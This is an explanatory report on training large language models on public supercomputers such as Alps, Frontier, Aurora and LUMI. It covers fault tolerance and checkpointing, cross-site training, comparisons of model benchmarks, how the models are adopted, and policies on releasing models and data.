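Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the inputs only loosely, saying that a save takes "a few seconds" and a failure occurs every "few hours". With ten seconds and six hours, the formula gives 11 minutes, less than half the interval the team chose. Each save may have delayed training by more than the pause itself, because the software wrote the checkpoint in the background and training slowed slightly until it had finished. The choice of interval hardly matters, though, because with the same inputs, saving every 11 minutes wastes 3% of the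 run and saving every 24 minutes wastes 4%.

The more nodes a job uses, the shorter the best interval between saves. If one node fails every $m$ hours on average, a job on $N$ similar nodes fails every $m/N$ hours. A job on four times as many nodes should therefore save twice as often.

### Chained jobs and borrowed nodes

A checkpoint also lets a run continue past the time limit on a job. CSCS raised the limit for large jobs to 48 hours, but a three-month run still needed at least 45 consecutive jobs. Each job queued the next one after passing its start-up checks. A Slurm setting allowed only one job with that name to run at a time, so the next job waited until the current one ended. A few minutes before the limit, Slurm sent the running job a signal, and the job saved a last checkpoint and stopped.

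This works well only if the next job can start immediately. CSCS gave the large jobs their own section of the queue, with spare nodes to replace any that failed. A user with the same scripts but no reserved nodes might wait days between jobs.

CSCS staff could also move nodes between clusters by manually relabeling and reconfiguring them, and they did this to speed up the run as the release date approached. After 4.4 trillion tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model went from 2,048 GPUs to 4,096. The team doubled the amount of text per step at the same time, so each GPU had as much work between exchanges as before, and the speed per GPU barely fell. At full speed, the remaining 10.6 trillion tokens needed about 41 days on 4,096 GPUs. They would have needed 83 days on 2,048, which would have made a September release very difficult.

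When other urgent projects took most of the Alps supercomputer, CSCS guaranteed Apertus only enough nodes to keep making some progress. Apertus also competed for nodes with candidates for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing. A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which uses water from Lake Lugano.

Training was surprisingly stable. The 70-billion-parameter model's measured error came out as an invalid number only once. The team suspected faulty hardware, went back to an earlier checkpoint and replayed the steps. It lost more time on an experiment with 8-bit arithmetic. Training ran about 26% faster for roughly 300 billion tokens, and then the model's error rose sharply. The team returned to 16-bit arithmetic and discarded that stretch, which was nearly a day's work for 4,096 GPUs at the higher speed.

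The 6 million GPU-hours given for the main run exclude failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run on 4,096 GPUs, with everything already set up, would realistically take 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At full speed, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days. The team therefore allowed about a third of the time for stops, restarts and slow periods, even after the repairs.

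### Why rare faults become certain

Reinforcement learning brought new problems because its software had rarely run on machines of this size. By default, every GPU loaded its own copy of the 150-gigabyte model from the file system, which could not handle thousands of simultaneous reads. The engineers changed the program to read the model once and distribute it over the network. Building a new version of the software package could take 8 to 10 hours, so testing even a small correction was slow.

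One fault shows particularly well what scale does. The software starts several programs on each node and gives each a network port, a number that other programs use to reach it. It picked the ports at random, and two programs on the same node occasionally got the same one. Coles and colleagues put the chance of a clash at about 0.6% at small scale. If that is the chance for one node, the chance of at least one clash on 256 nodes is

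$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{256} \approx 0.79,$$

close to the 78% that they report. On 1,024 nodes it would be 99.8%. A developer who tests on one node will probably never see the fault, while a team on 256 nodes will see it on most attempts.

A large cluster can have frequent hardware failures even when each part lasts for years. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. Five years divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes, so the first link failure would probably come within half an hour.

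CSCS has developed short tests that users can run just before a large job to find bad nodes. The tests, described in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025), check for overheated GPUs, occupied memory and slow network links. If a node fails a test, the job can drop it or stop before wasting thousands of GPU-hours. The results can also go to a central service, so the next team doesn't receive the same bad node. Previously, research groups wrote their own tests and kept private lists of nodes to avoid.

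### Earlier tests on Frontier and later runs on Aurora

When Oak Ridge researchers tried very large models on Frontier in 2023, they first had to find out whether the standard software would run there. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) describes how they adapted code written for Nvidia GPUs to Frontier's AMD chips, then used an automated search to find good ways of dividing a model among GPUs. Each trial ran for up to 20 minutes on as many as 16 nodes, and many ran out of memory. The search and separate tests favoured splitting individual layers only within a node, where the links are fastest.

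With these settings the researchers ran a trillion-parameter model for ten steps and reached 32% of the chips' peak speed. The largest test used 384 nodes. Nobody fully trained such a model, although headlines about a trillion-parameter model on Frontier refer to this study. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big*, the tests lasted a few hours and used about 100 million tokens. Dash and colleagues estimated that a full run on 20 trillion tokens would take $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At the speed they measured, that would have required more than nine months of uninterrupted computing on all of Frontier.

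The 32% utilisation was a disappointment at the time. Feiyi Wang, one of the researchers, called it "decent but not decent enough". Apertus later sustained about the same utilisation for months on newer Nvidia chips. Sustaining it was the harder part, which the ten-step test did not measure.

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models called Mula, which Intel trained with its own training library. Each Aurora GPU consists of two tiles that software treats as separate processors, and the machine has 127,488 tiles. Intel trained two small models on 4 trillion tokens each, using 3,072 tiles, or 2.4% of the machine. One had 1.3 billion weights, and the other was a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion weights, of which each token used 1.3 billion. By the $6ND$ rule, each run took about $3 \times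 10^{22}$ operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the Apertus total.

The biggest Mula model has 220 billion weights, 10 billion of them active. When Intel increased the number of tiles from 384 to 12,288, each tile still worked at about 90% of its original speed. That figure is relative to Aurora's own speed on fewer tiles, so it doesn't show what share of the chips' peak speed the training reached. The amount of text per step also grew with the number of tiles, which makes high efficiency easier to achieve than in the Apertus test, where the team kept that amount fixed. Intel stopped training the 220-billion model after 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of what the small models received. The Mula runs therefore show that Aurora can train a small model on a lot of text and start training a large one on many tiles, but not that it can keep a large model training for months.

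Intel handled failures much as CSCS did, with some additions. Its library keeps two checkpoints and always overwrites the older one, so a crash during a save still leaves a good copy. It also keeps copies of the weights alone, which take an eighth of the space, in case training goes wrong and the team has to return to a much earlier point. Jobs start with a few spare nodes. If a node crashes or starts producing invalid numbers, the library stops the job, swaps in a spare and restarts automatically.

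### One model on three supercomputers

Public computing time comes in separate grants on separate machines. A team that has won time on Snellius in Amsterdam, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee can't normally combine it, because training needs constant communication and the centres have separate queues and file systems. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026), Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues reported a test in which they trained one model with 0.6 billion weights across these three machines, which are up to 7,400 kilometres apart.

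The method builds on DiLoCo, a technique that lets groups of chips train with little communication. Each site starts from the same weights and trains alone for $H$ steps. It then sends a central server the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The server combines the differences as follows:

$$U_{t+1} = W_t + 0.7 \sum_i q_i d_i.$$

Here $W_t$ is the shared set of weights in round $t$, $d_i$ is the change from site $i$, and $q_i$ is that site's share of the tokens processed. The factor 0.7 tempers the combined change. The server then compares the result with the one from the round before and moves the weights further the same way:

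$$W_{t+1} = U_{t+1} + 0.9\,(U_{t+1} - U_t).$$

This extra push keeps the weights going in a direction on which successive rounds agree.

The exchange and the checkpoint took about 110 seconds per round, regardless of how long the sites had trained in between. That was 32% of the total time with 100 steps per round and 5.7% with 1,000. But longer rounds let the sites' models drift further apart before the server merges them.

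Queues were the other obstacle. Snellius allows jobs of up to 120 hours, LUMI 48 and Frontier 24, and none starts a job on demand. The researchers therefore designed the run so that any site could leave or join between rounds. A coordinator assigned each site small blocks of text and reclaimed them if the site stopped signaling that it was still running. In a run of nearly 24 hours, sites dropped out four times. The coordinator reclaimed 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had assigned, and no block was lost or trained on twice. Frontier completed 1,181 blocks and Snellius 215, so an equal split decided in advance would have left Snellius far behind.

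The resulting model was clearly worse than one trained in the usual way. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The three-site model scored 34.7, against 28.2 for a model trained on Snellius alone with the same number of steps. A run on just LUMI and Snellius scored 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, while Snellius alone needed under six. The three-site score overstates how well the method works, because LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway through and Snellius finished that run alone. With a better learning rate, training on Snellius alone reached 24.5.

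The three-site test was also tiny, using the equivalent of one node at each centre. Each exchange moved 1.3 gibibytes of weights. A model the size of Apertus would need to move about a hundred times as much, which would take more than two and a half hours per exchange at the same transfer rate. Faster links and better software could cut that a lot, but for now a team with enough time on one machine is better off using only that machine. The coordinator and its data-lending system look more useful than the merging, since they would also help a run that moves from one centre to another as grants expire.

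### What a private cluster avoids

A private lab that gives a whole cluster to one run has no queue between jobs, no 48-hour time limit and no other users' work, such as climate models, slowing down its disks. It can choose a network, file system and operating system for training alone, update them when it likes, and has more people to maintain them. Schuppli and colleagues say that publicly funded centres work under tighter limits than leading commercial ones, which makes it harder to build such tools and keep systems reliable.

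Breakdowns are routine on company clusters, as they are on Alps. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, with hardware causing 78% of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run still spent more than 90% of its time training, and that ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The 90-day estimate for Apertus included 59 days of pure computing, or about 65%. This is a planning estimate, and the remaining time covers slow periods as well as stops, so the true gap between Apertus and the company runs is probably smaller.

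Alps may also have failed more often for its size than Meta's cluster. At Meta's rate, a job on 4,096 GPUs would fail about every 12 hours, while the Apertus team planned for a failure every few hours. This could be partly because Alps was new and had reached full capacity only in 2024.

Private labs recover faster partly because they find faults faster. ByteDance's monitoring detects a crashed network card in 30 seconds, whereas the standard software takes about ten minutes to time out, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Other faults are harder to detect because a damaged chip can return wrong results without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes six of Meta's interruptions to such faults and cites Google's estimate of one every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes 37 interruptions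 from numerical errors in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced them to seven servers in investigations that took from several hours to several days.

Storage and networks cause trouble on dedicated machines too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a storage bottleneck in saving checkpoints on a production cluster of only 504 GPUs. OpenAI developed a new network protocol for large training clusters with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, which it announced in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). CSCS instead worked with its suppliers to correct its existing network software.

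A large training cluster is not always available for a single run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks down in detail 21.9 days of pre-training on 6,144 GPUs. For 1.7 of those days, the operators were using the cluster for something else. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, usually in about ten minutes, and 77% of the total time went into steps that counted towards the final model.

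## The models trained on public machines and how they compare

Research teams have trained dozens of language models on public supercomputers since 2022, and most of these models are small. Apertus is by far the largest with published figures. Several projects announced large models but have so far released only small ones.

### BLOOM and the other early runs

BLOOM was the first very large model trained on a public machine. BigScience, a group of about a thousand volunteer researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained it from March to July 2022 on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs in Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer near Paris. It had 176 billion weights and read 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. By the $6ND$ rule, training took about $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier.

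BLOOM's design was already out of date when its training run ended. It had been trained on about two tokens per weight, and researchers at DeepMind had shown that spring that a smaller model trained on around twenty tokens per weight performs better for the same amount of computing. Apertus was later trained on more than two hundred. A Finnish group still used BLOOM's weights in 2023, training them further on LUMI to improve the model's Finnish.

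In the United States, the early work used GPT-NeoX, training software from the research group EleutherAI. The start-up Together and several academic partners adapted it to run on Summit at Oak Ridge, and in 2023 they released the RedPajama-INCITE models, which have 3 and 7 billion weights and were trained on up to a trillion tokens. Oak Ridge researchers used the same software on Frontier to train FORGE, a set of models with up to 26 billion weights, on scientific papers.

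In Japan, a group of universities and companies trained Fugaku-LLM on Fugaku, a supercomputer without GPUs, using 13,824 nodes, just under a tenth of the machine. The model, which came out in May 2024, had 13 billion weights and was trained on 380 billion tokens, so training it took roughly a thirteenth of the computing used for BLOOM. The Swallow project used ABCI, a Japanese government machine with GPUs, to continue training Meta's Llama 2 on Japanese text, which took less computing than training a model from scratch.

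### National and European language models

Most current efforts are European. The Finnish company Silo AI (since bought by AMD) and the University of Turku used LUMI to train Poro, a model for Finnish, English and code. For its successor, Poro 2, they started from Meta's Llama 3.1 instead of training from scratch. The company Tilde also used LUMI to train TildeOpen, which has 30 billion weights. LUMI's operators say it is up to 30% more efficient at processing European languages than leading global models, but that refers to the computing needed to produce text, not the quality of the text.

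Researchers at Sapienza University in Italy trained Minerva on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna. The model has about 7 billion weights and was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens. Germany's Teuken was trained on a machine at Jülich, and Spain's Salamandra and the larger ALIA-40B were trained on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona.

EuroLLM is a collaboration led from Lisbon whose models cover the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The models have grown from 1.7 billion weights to 9 billion and then 22 billion. The technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), describes training on about 4 trillion tokens in three phases, with the best text used in the last phase. The team released the weights, its web data and its code.

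OpenEuroLLM is a separate project despite the similar name, with 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres. Its first models were small. *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (OpenEuroLLM, 2025) describes 38 of them, each covering a single language, with 2.15 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In December 2025 the project won more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That is more than the main Apertus run used, but it is split among four machines, and the chips in LUMI and Leonardo are older. Three months later, the project's leader, Jan Hajič, still named computing for the final models as a major problem in *First year progress and next steps* (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

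In that progress report, the project promised a model with 8 billion weights by the summer. It released one with 9 billion in early December, on the 3rd according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026). OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes it as a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request. A chat version should follow within weeks. About 80% of the training text was English, mathematics and code, and the rest was in other languages. OpenEuroLLM calls Prelude "experimental" and says a model with 32 billion weights is in its early stages.

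In July 2026, CSCS (2026) and the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL announced the release of Apertus 1.5, the second version of the Swiss team's model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team continued training the 2025 models instead of starting again. They trained the 70-billion-weight version on 2 trillion more tokens and the 8-billion-weight version on 4 trillion more, and taught both to take images and sound as input. For the larger model, this added about an eighth to the computing used to train the original.

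| Model | Machine | Weights | Tokens | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 366 billion | July 2022 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Weights, code, part of the data |
| Poro 34B | LUMI, Finland | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2024 | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ | Fully open |
| ALIA-40B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 40 billion | over 9 trillion | 2025 | about $2 \times 10^{24}$ | Weights and code |
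| TildeOpen | LUMI, Finland | 30 billion | about 2 trillion | September 2025 | about $4 \times 10^{23}$ | Weights |
| Apertus 1.0 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | September 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ | Fully open |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | Winter 2025–26 | $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ | Fully open |
| Apertus 1.5 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 2 trillion more | July 2026 | $0.8 \times 10^{24}$ more | Fully open |
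| Prelude 9B | Leonardo, Italy | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | December 2026 | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | Fully open; data for the last phase to follow |

Training EuroLLM-22B and Prelude each took only about 40% more computing than training BLOOM did in 2022. Over the same period, the computing used in the largest private training runs grew about 400-fold, from Google's PaLM to GPT-6 Astra. Machine size doesn't explain the difference, because Prelude ran on 256 of Leonardo's roughly 3,500 GPU nodes and could have been a much larger run with more of them.

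### Models for science

American laboratories have mostly focused on scientific models. In 2022 a team led from Argonne built GenSLM, a family of genome models with 25 million to 25 billion weights. They process DNA in codons, the groups of three letters that code for one amino acid, as a language model processes words, but language tests don't measure how good they are. The team trained them on about 110 million gene sequences from microbes and then on 1.5 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, to identify dangerous variants. It used Argonne's Polaris and Selene, which belongs to Nvidia. The work won a special Gordon Bell Prize for COVID-19 research.

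AuroraGPT, also at Argonne, is much closer to an ordinary language model. Argonne National Laboratory plans a series of models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more weights, each trained on about 2 trillion tokens of general text, code and scientific data, according to its *AuroraGPT*. The team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 to Aurora's chips and cut the time to index the training text from about an hour to two minutes. The team has finished training one model on 2 trillion tokens, but Argonne doesn't give its size or any test scores.

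The top of the planned range also looks odd by current standards. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens would have five tokens per weight, not many more than BLOOM. Training it would take about $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly three quarters of the Apertus total. A smaller model trained on more text would probably be better and take less computation to run. Intel trained the Mula models on Aurora in a separate effort.

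DOE has funded a consortium called ModCon to build scientific models for the Genesis Mission, using the national laboratories' data and computers. The consortium's launch announcement described planned work and named no finished model.

### State-backed models on other people's machines

Outside Europe and the United States, governments that wanted a large national model have often paid to rent GPUs. Japan's largest public effort, the 172-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3 from the National Institute of Informatics, was trained on rented Google Cloud machines with a government subsidy, rather than on Fugaku or ABCI. It was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens and used roughly 70 times as much compute as Fugaku-LLM.

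India subsidises access to GPUs in private data centres, and the start-up Sarvam received access to 4,096 of them to train models from scratch. In early 2026, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights. South Korea chose five company-led teams in 2025 and supported some of them with GPUs rented from SK Telecom and Naver, which each led one of the teams. It dropped two of the five teams in January 2026.

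In 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state institute in Shenzhen, and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a model with up to 200 billion weights, on 2,048 Huawei chips. The laboratory released only the smaller versions. China's best-known models today, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, come from companies. In Britain, University College London and its partners used a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, to further train an existing Nvidia model in Welsh.

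### Scores on the same tests

Comparing published scores is risky because teams write prompts and extract answers differently. The first Apertus report gave the 70-billion-parameter model 73.0% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, because it allowed ten attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the same model gets 46.6%. Every figure in the table below therefore comes from tests that Xu and colleagues ran themselves.

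MMLU-Pro has difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Global-MMLU has knowledge questions in 15 languages, and SwitzerlandQA, which the Apertus team wrote, has questions about Switzerland. OLMo is a fully open model from Ai2, an American non-profit. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 4 are open-weight models. All figures are percentages.

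| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 44.7 | 56.4 | 49.1 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 84.8 |
| GPQA | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| MATH-500 | 34.4 | 64.0 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| HumanEval | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
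| Global-MMLU | 62.9 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 67.3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved a lot in a year, especially in mathematics, programming and following instructions. It is still far behind Gemma 4, which has fewer than half as many weights. GPQA has four possible answers per question, so random guessing would score 25%. Neither public model does much better.

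These scores are for direct answers. When the models are allowed to reason at length before answering, the gap in mathematics is much larger. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, Apertus 1.5 70B scores 21.7% and the reasoning version of OLMo 3.1 scores 78.8%.

Apertus 1.0 was well behind other models when it was released in September 2025. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported that it scored 30.8% on a broad mathematics test on which Google's Gemma 3, then six months old, scored 71.1%. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, scored above 85% on the hardest part of GPQA.

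More recent comparisons with closed models are less complete. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* lists the first Apertus at 27.2% on GPQA and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at 93.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, it lists Apertus at 5.5% and GPT-5.5 at 44.3%. LLMBase is only an aggregator, but its GPQA figure for Apertus is close to the team's own. MMLU-Pro no longer separates the best closed models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1%, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis has dropped the test as too easy. Closed models have improved further since then.

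### Equal computing, unequal results

Llama 3.3 is the most informative comparison in the table. It has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took almost exactly as much computing as that of Apertus 1.0. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, nineteen months before Apertus 1.5, but still leads the newer model on all seven tests, a gap that the size of the final run can't explain.

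Part of the gap existed before the models were fine-tuned for chat. On MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 65.2% for the Apertus base model and 75.9% for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 base model. After fine-tuning, the gap between Apertus and Llama 3.3 was 18 points. The two tests used different set-ups, so this split is rough, but it suggests that both the training text and the later stages contributed to Apertus's lower scores.

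The Swiss team had deliberately left out sources whose owners objected and given about 40% of the tokens to languages other than English, leaving fewer for the English material that most tests draw on. It had also not yet used reinforcement learning. Version 1.5 added it, and the later training stages raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average over 37 tests from 52.2% to 61.2%. Those stages depend on trial and error, which private labs have more resources for.

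Openness itself is probably not the main problem. Ai2 also published the data for OLMo 3, and it trained the model with about 1.4 million GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what Apertus took. K2-V2, a fully open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, is the same size as Apertus and scores 73.3% on MMLU-Pro. However, neither team had the same language goals as the Apertus team.

EuroLLM-22B took about a twelfth as much computing to train as Apertus 1.0, but beat it on eight of the ten English tests in the EuroLLM team's own comparison. Xu and colleagues also found it ahead on MMLU-Pro, mathematics and programming. Apertus 1.5 has since overtaken EuroLLM-22B on nearly everything.

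### Did they do what they were built for?

The teams behind the public models mainly aimed to serve neglected languages, use text lawfully and let others check and reuse the work. None of them set out to beat GPT-6. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, told CSCS that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

EuroLLM-22B translates very well but trails other models on knowledge. On FLORES, a standard translation test, it scores 88.9 for the official EU languages, compared with 88.8 for Gemma 3 27B. On the newer and harder WMT25, Gemma leads by 83.9 to 80.9. On a version of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, in EU languages, EuroLLM-22B gets 46.8%, OLMo 3.1 gets 58.9% although its developers concentrated on English, and a Qwen model of similar size gets 73.1%. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained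 in Europe* claims performance competitive with or better than that of industry models of comparable size. That claim is fair for translation but wrong for most other tasks, according to the project's own tables.

Xu and colleagues write that the smaller Apertus 1.5 trails Qwen3.5-9B by 13 points on English knowledge tests but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural ones. The smaller gap holds for the typical multilingual or cultural test in their table, but the average over all twelve is about six points, because Qwen leads by 14 or 15 points on two broad knowledge tests and by 27 on a logic test. Even on SwitzerlandQA, Llama and Gemma beat the larger Apertus.

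Apertus's clearest success is in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages and one that commercial developers have little reason to support. Bilingual annotators rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a regional variety of Romansh, from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1, up from 51.8 for its predecessor, while EuroLLM-22B scored 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3 scored zero. The annotators came from the Apertus team and its professional contacts, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to bias. Translations into Swiss German are still poor, at 34.2 for the Bern dialect. On government texts, an automatic measure puts Gemma 4 slightly ahead of Apertus in all twelve translation directions between German, French, Italian and English, so a Swiss office that does not need Romansh gains little in quality by choosing Apertus.

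The pattern is similar for speech, though performance is worse overall. In Polish, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model gets 44% of words wrong. That is much better than three other open models, which get 65% to 99% wrong, but still not good enough to use.

As part of its work on lawful data, the team tested whether Apertus repeats its training text word for word. It trained the first version with the "Goldfish" method, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation so that the model never learns a passage in full. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and then asked the model to continue them. Its continuations resembled the originals no more than they resembled books it had not seen. It closely reproduced only 22 of 10,672 extracts, all from works that are widely available online, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays.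 The method uses the preceding 50 tokens to decide whether to leave out the next one, so different tokens are left out when a copy has different line breaks, and the model can piece the passage together from several copies.

### Who uses them

Apertus has the best adoption data. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads in the first year, at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived models. Downloads don't show whether anyone went on to use the model, so the named users are better evidence. The canton of Ticino is switching to Apertus to translate administrative documents, and its migration office benefits most because it handles sensitive papers in many languages. The Basel news site Bajour runs the model on its own hardware to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

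Others picked Apertus because they could see how it was made. AI Singapore built a version of its Southeast Asian model SEA-LION on it and told Swissinfo that it needed to know exactly what data Apertus was trained on. EPFL researchers used it for MeditronFO, an open framework for medical models. The organisation Current AI also built a chatbot on it, according to Petersen in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

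Ordinary users were less impressed, and some called the first version of Apertus "unusable" within weeks. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city, but told Swissinfo it had not used the model for any client. Version 1.5 gives more useful answers but still sticks less closely than commercial models to the sources it receives, which is what Liip cares about most. Artificialy, a Ticino company, likes Apertus for translation but finds it worse than other open-weight models at tasks with several steps. One of its specialists estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

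There is much less evidence that EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and AuroraGPT are being used. Prelude has only just come out and is a base model meant for other developers. The Swiss roadmap projects Apertus 2.0 for 2027, but Public AI, which runs Apertus for international users, promised it in "months, not years" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

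## What gets published and what is held back

Most of the public models described so far are free to download, but the usual conditions on public computing time don't require this. Researchers are expected to publish their results, which in most sciences means a paper. A team that trains a language model can publish a paper about it without releasing the weights, as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen did with its largest PanGu-α model.

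### Free computing in return for papers

The main route to Frontier and Aurora is INCITE, a DOE programme that awards up to 60% of the time on the two machines. For 2026, INCITE (2024) expected typical awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. On Frontier, the upper figure is 8 million GPU-hours, or about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations at the utilisation of the Apertus run. That is half the computation used to train Apertus, so INCITE's conditions could apply to quite large models.

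INCITE gives researchers free computing time unless they want to keep their results private. In return, it expects them to publish in open, peer-reviewed literature. The rule was firmer in 2008, when ASCR, the DOE office behind the programme, wrote that non-proprietary results "must be made available to the DOE and to the public".

Companies can keep their results private by paying the full cost of the computing. INCITE calls this proprietary use and defines it by the results, so running secret software or loading secret data does not count by itself.

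This definition suits simulations better than language models. A model's weights are data the machine generated, so a company would probably have to pay if it wanted to keep them as a trade secret. A university could probably avoid paying if it published a paper and simply never posted the weights.

US government-funded work also falls under public-access rules. A White House memorandum of August 2022 gave agencies until the end of 2025 to make papers from research they fund free to read on publication. It also told them to open up the data behind those papers, but did not settle whether model weights count as data needed to check a paper.

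Europe has a similar arrangement. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, any European organisation, including a company, can apply for free computing time for "Open Science research", meaning research whose results are made openly accessible. Users generally promise to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help with events that publicise the work and submit a final report.

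Under LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, AI start-ups and other small AI firms can get free computing "for innovation purposes", including for projects of more than 50,000 GPU-hours, while other industrial users can pay for what they use. EuroHPC JU lists the same three general duties for this scheme as for researchers. They do not include releasing the model, although a particular call can add conditions. A European start-up may therefore be able to train a commercial model on a public machine for free, whereas an American one that wanted to keep its results private would have to pay.

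Prize competitions have more explicit rules about releasing models. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, the five winners of the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge had to train a model with at least 30 billion weights on a European supercomputer, then either release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A winner could therefore meet the requirement without releasing the model.

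The next competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, was for a model with more than 400 billion weights. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, and said the consortium's model would be open source and "openly available" (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

### What a release can contain

Most users want the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model, fine-tune it or study the calculations inside it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, so running it at that precision requires more than one ordinary GPU.

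Training code lets another team see how the developers trained the model and repeat the method. With the training data, outsiders can also look for the source of a false claim in the model's output, or check whether test questions were in that data. Some developers instead publish a data recipe, a list of sources and the scripts that turn them into training text. Others can use it to rebuild the data as long as the sources stay online and unchanged.

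Researchers can compare intermediate checkpoints to find out when a model learned to do something or memorised a passage. They can also restart training from one of these checkpoints with different data, which takes much less compute than training again from the beginning.

Training logs record the model's error and other measurements at each step. The Apertus logs show that the larger model did not improve as expected in the final phase of training, when the team lowered the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they had set the rate too low earlier, and say a tight schedule kept them from testing more values at scale. Other teams can learn from this problem, which they could not have found from the finished weights alone.

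The licence determines what people may legally do with these files. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive terms that Meta can revoke, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, and a company can also stop releasing new models at any time. BLOOM's licence prohibited a list of harmful uses. Apertus uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use and modification and has no such list.

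### How the Apertus team chose its data

The Apertus team built its training text mostly from existing collections of web pages, gathered between 2013 and 2024. Many site owners had since used robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files normally apply the version in force when the crawler visits. The Apertus team applied the objections in force in January 2025 to pages collected in all the earlier years.

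The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It fetched each site's current robots.txt where it could and looked for rules aimed at a list of AI crawlers. If a site blocked these crawlers, the team removed its blocked content from every year of the collection, which cut about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

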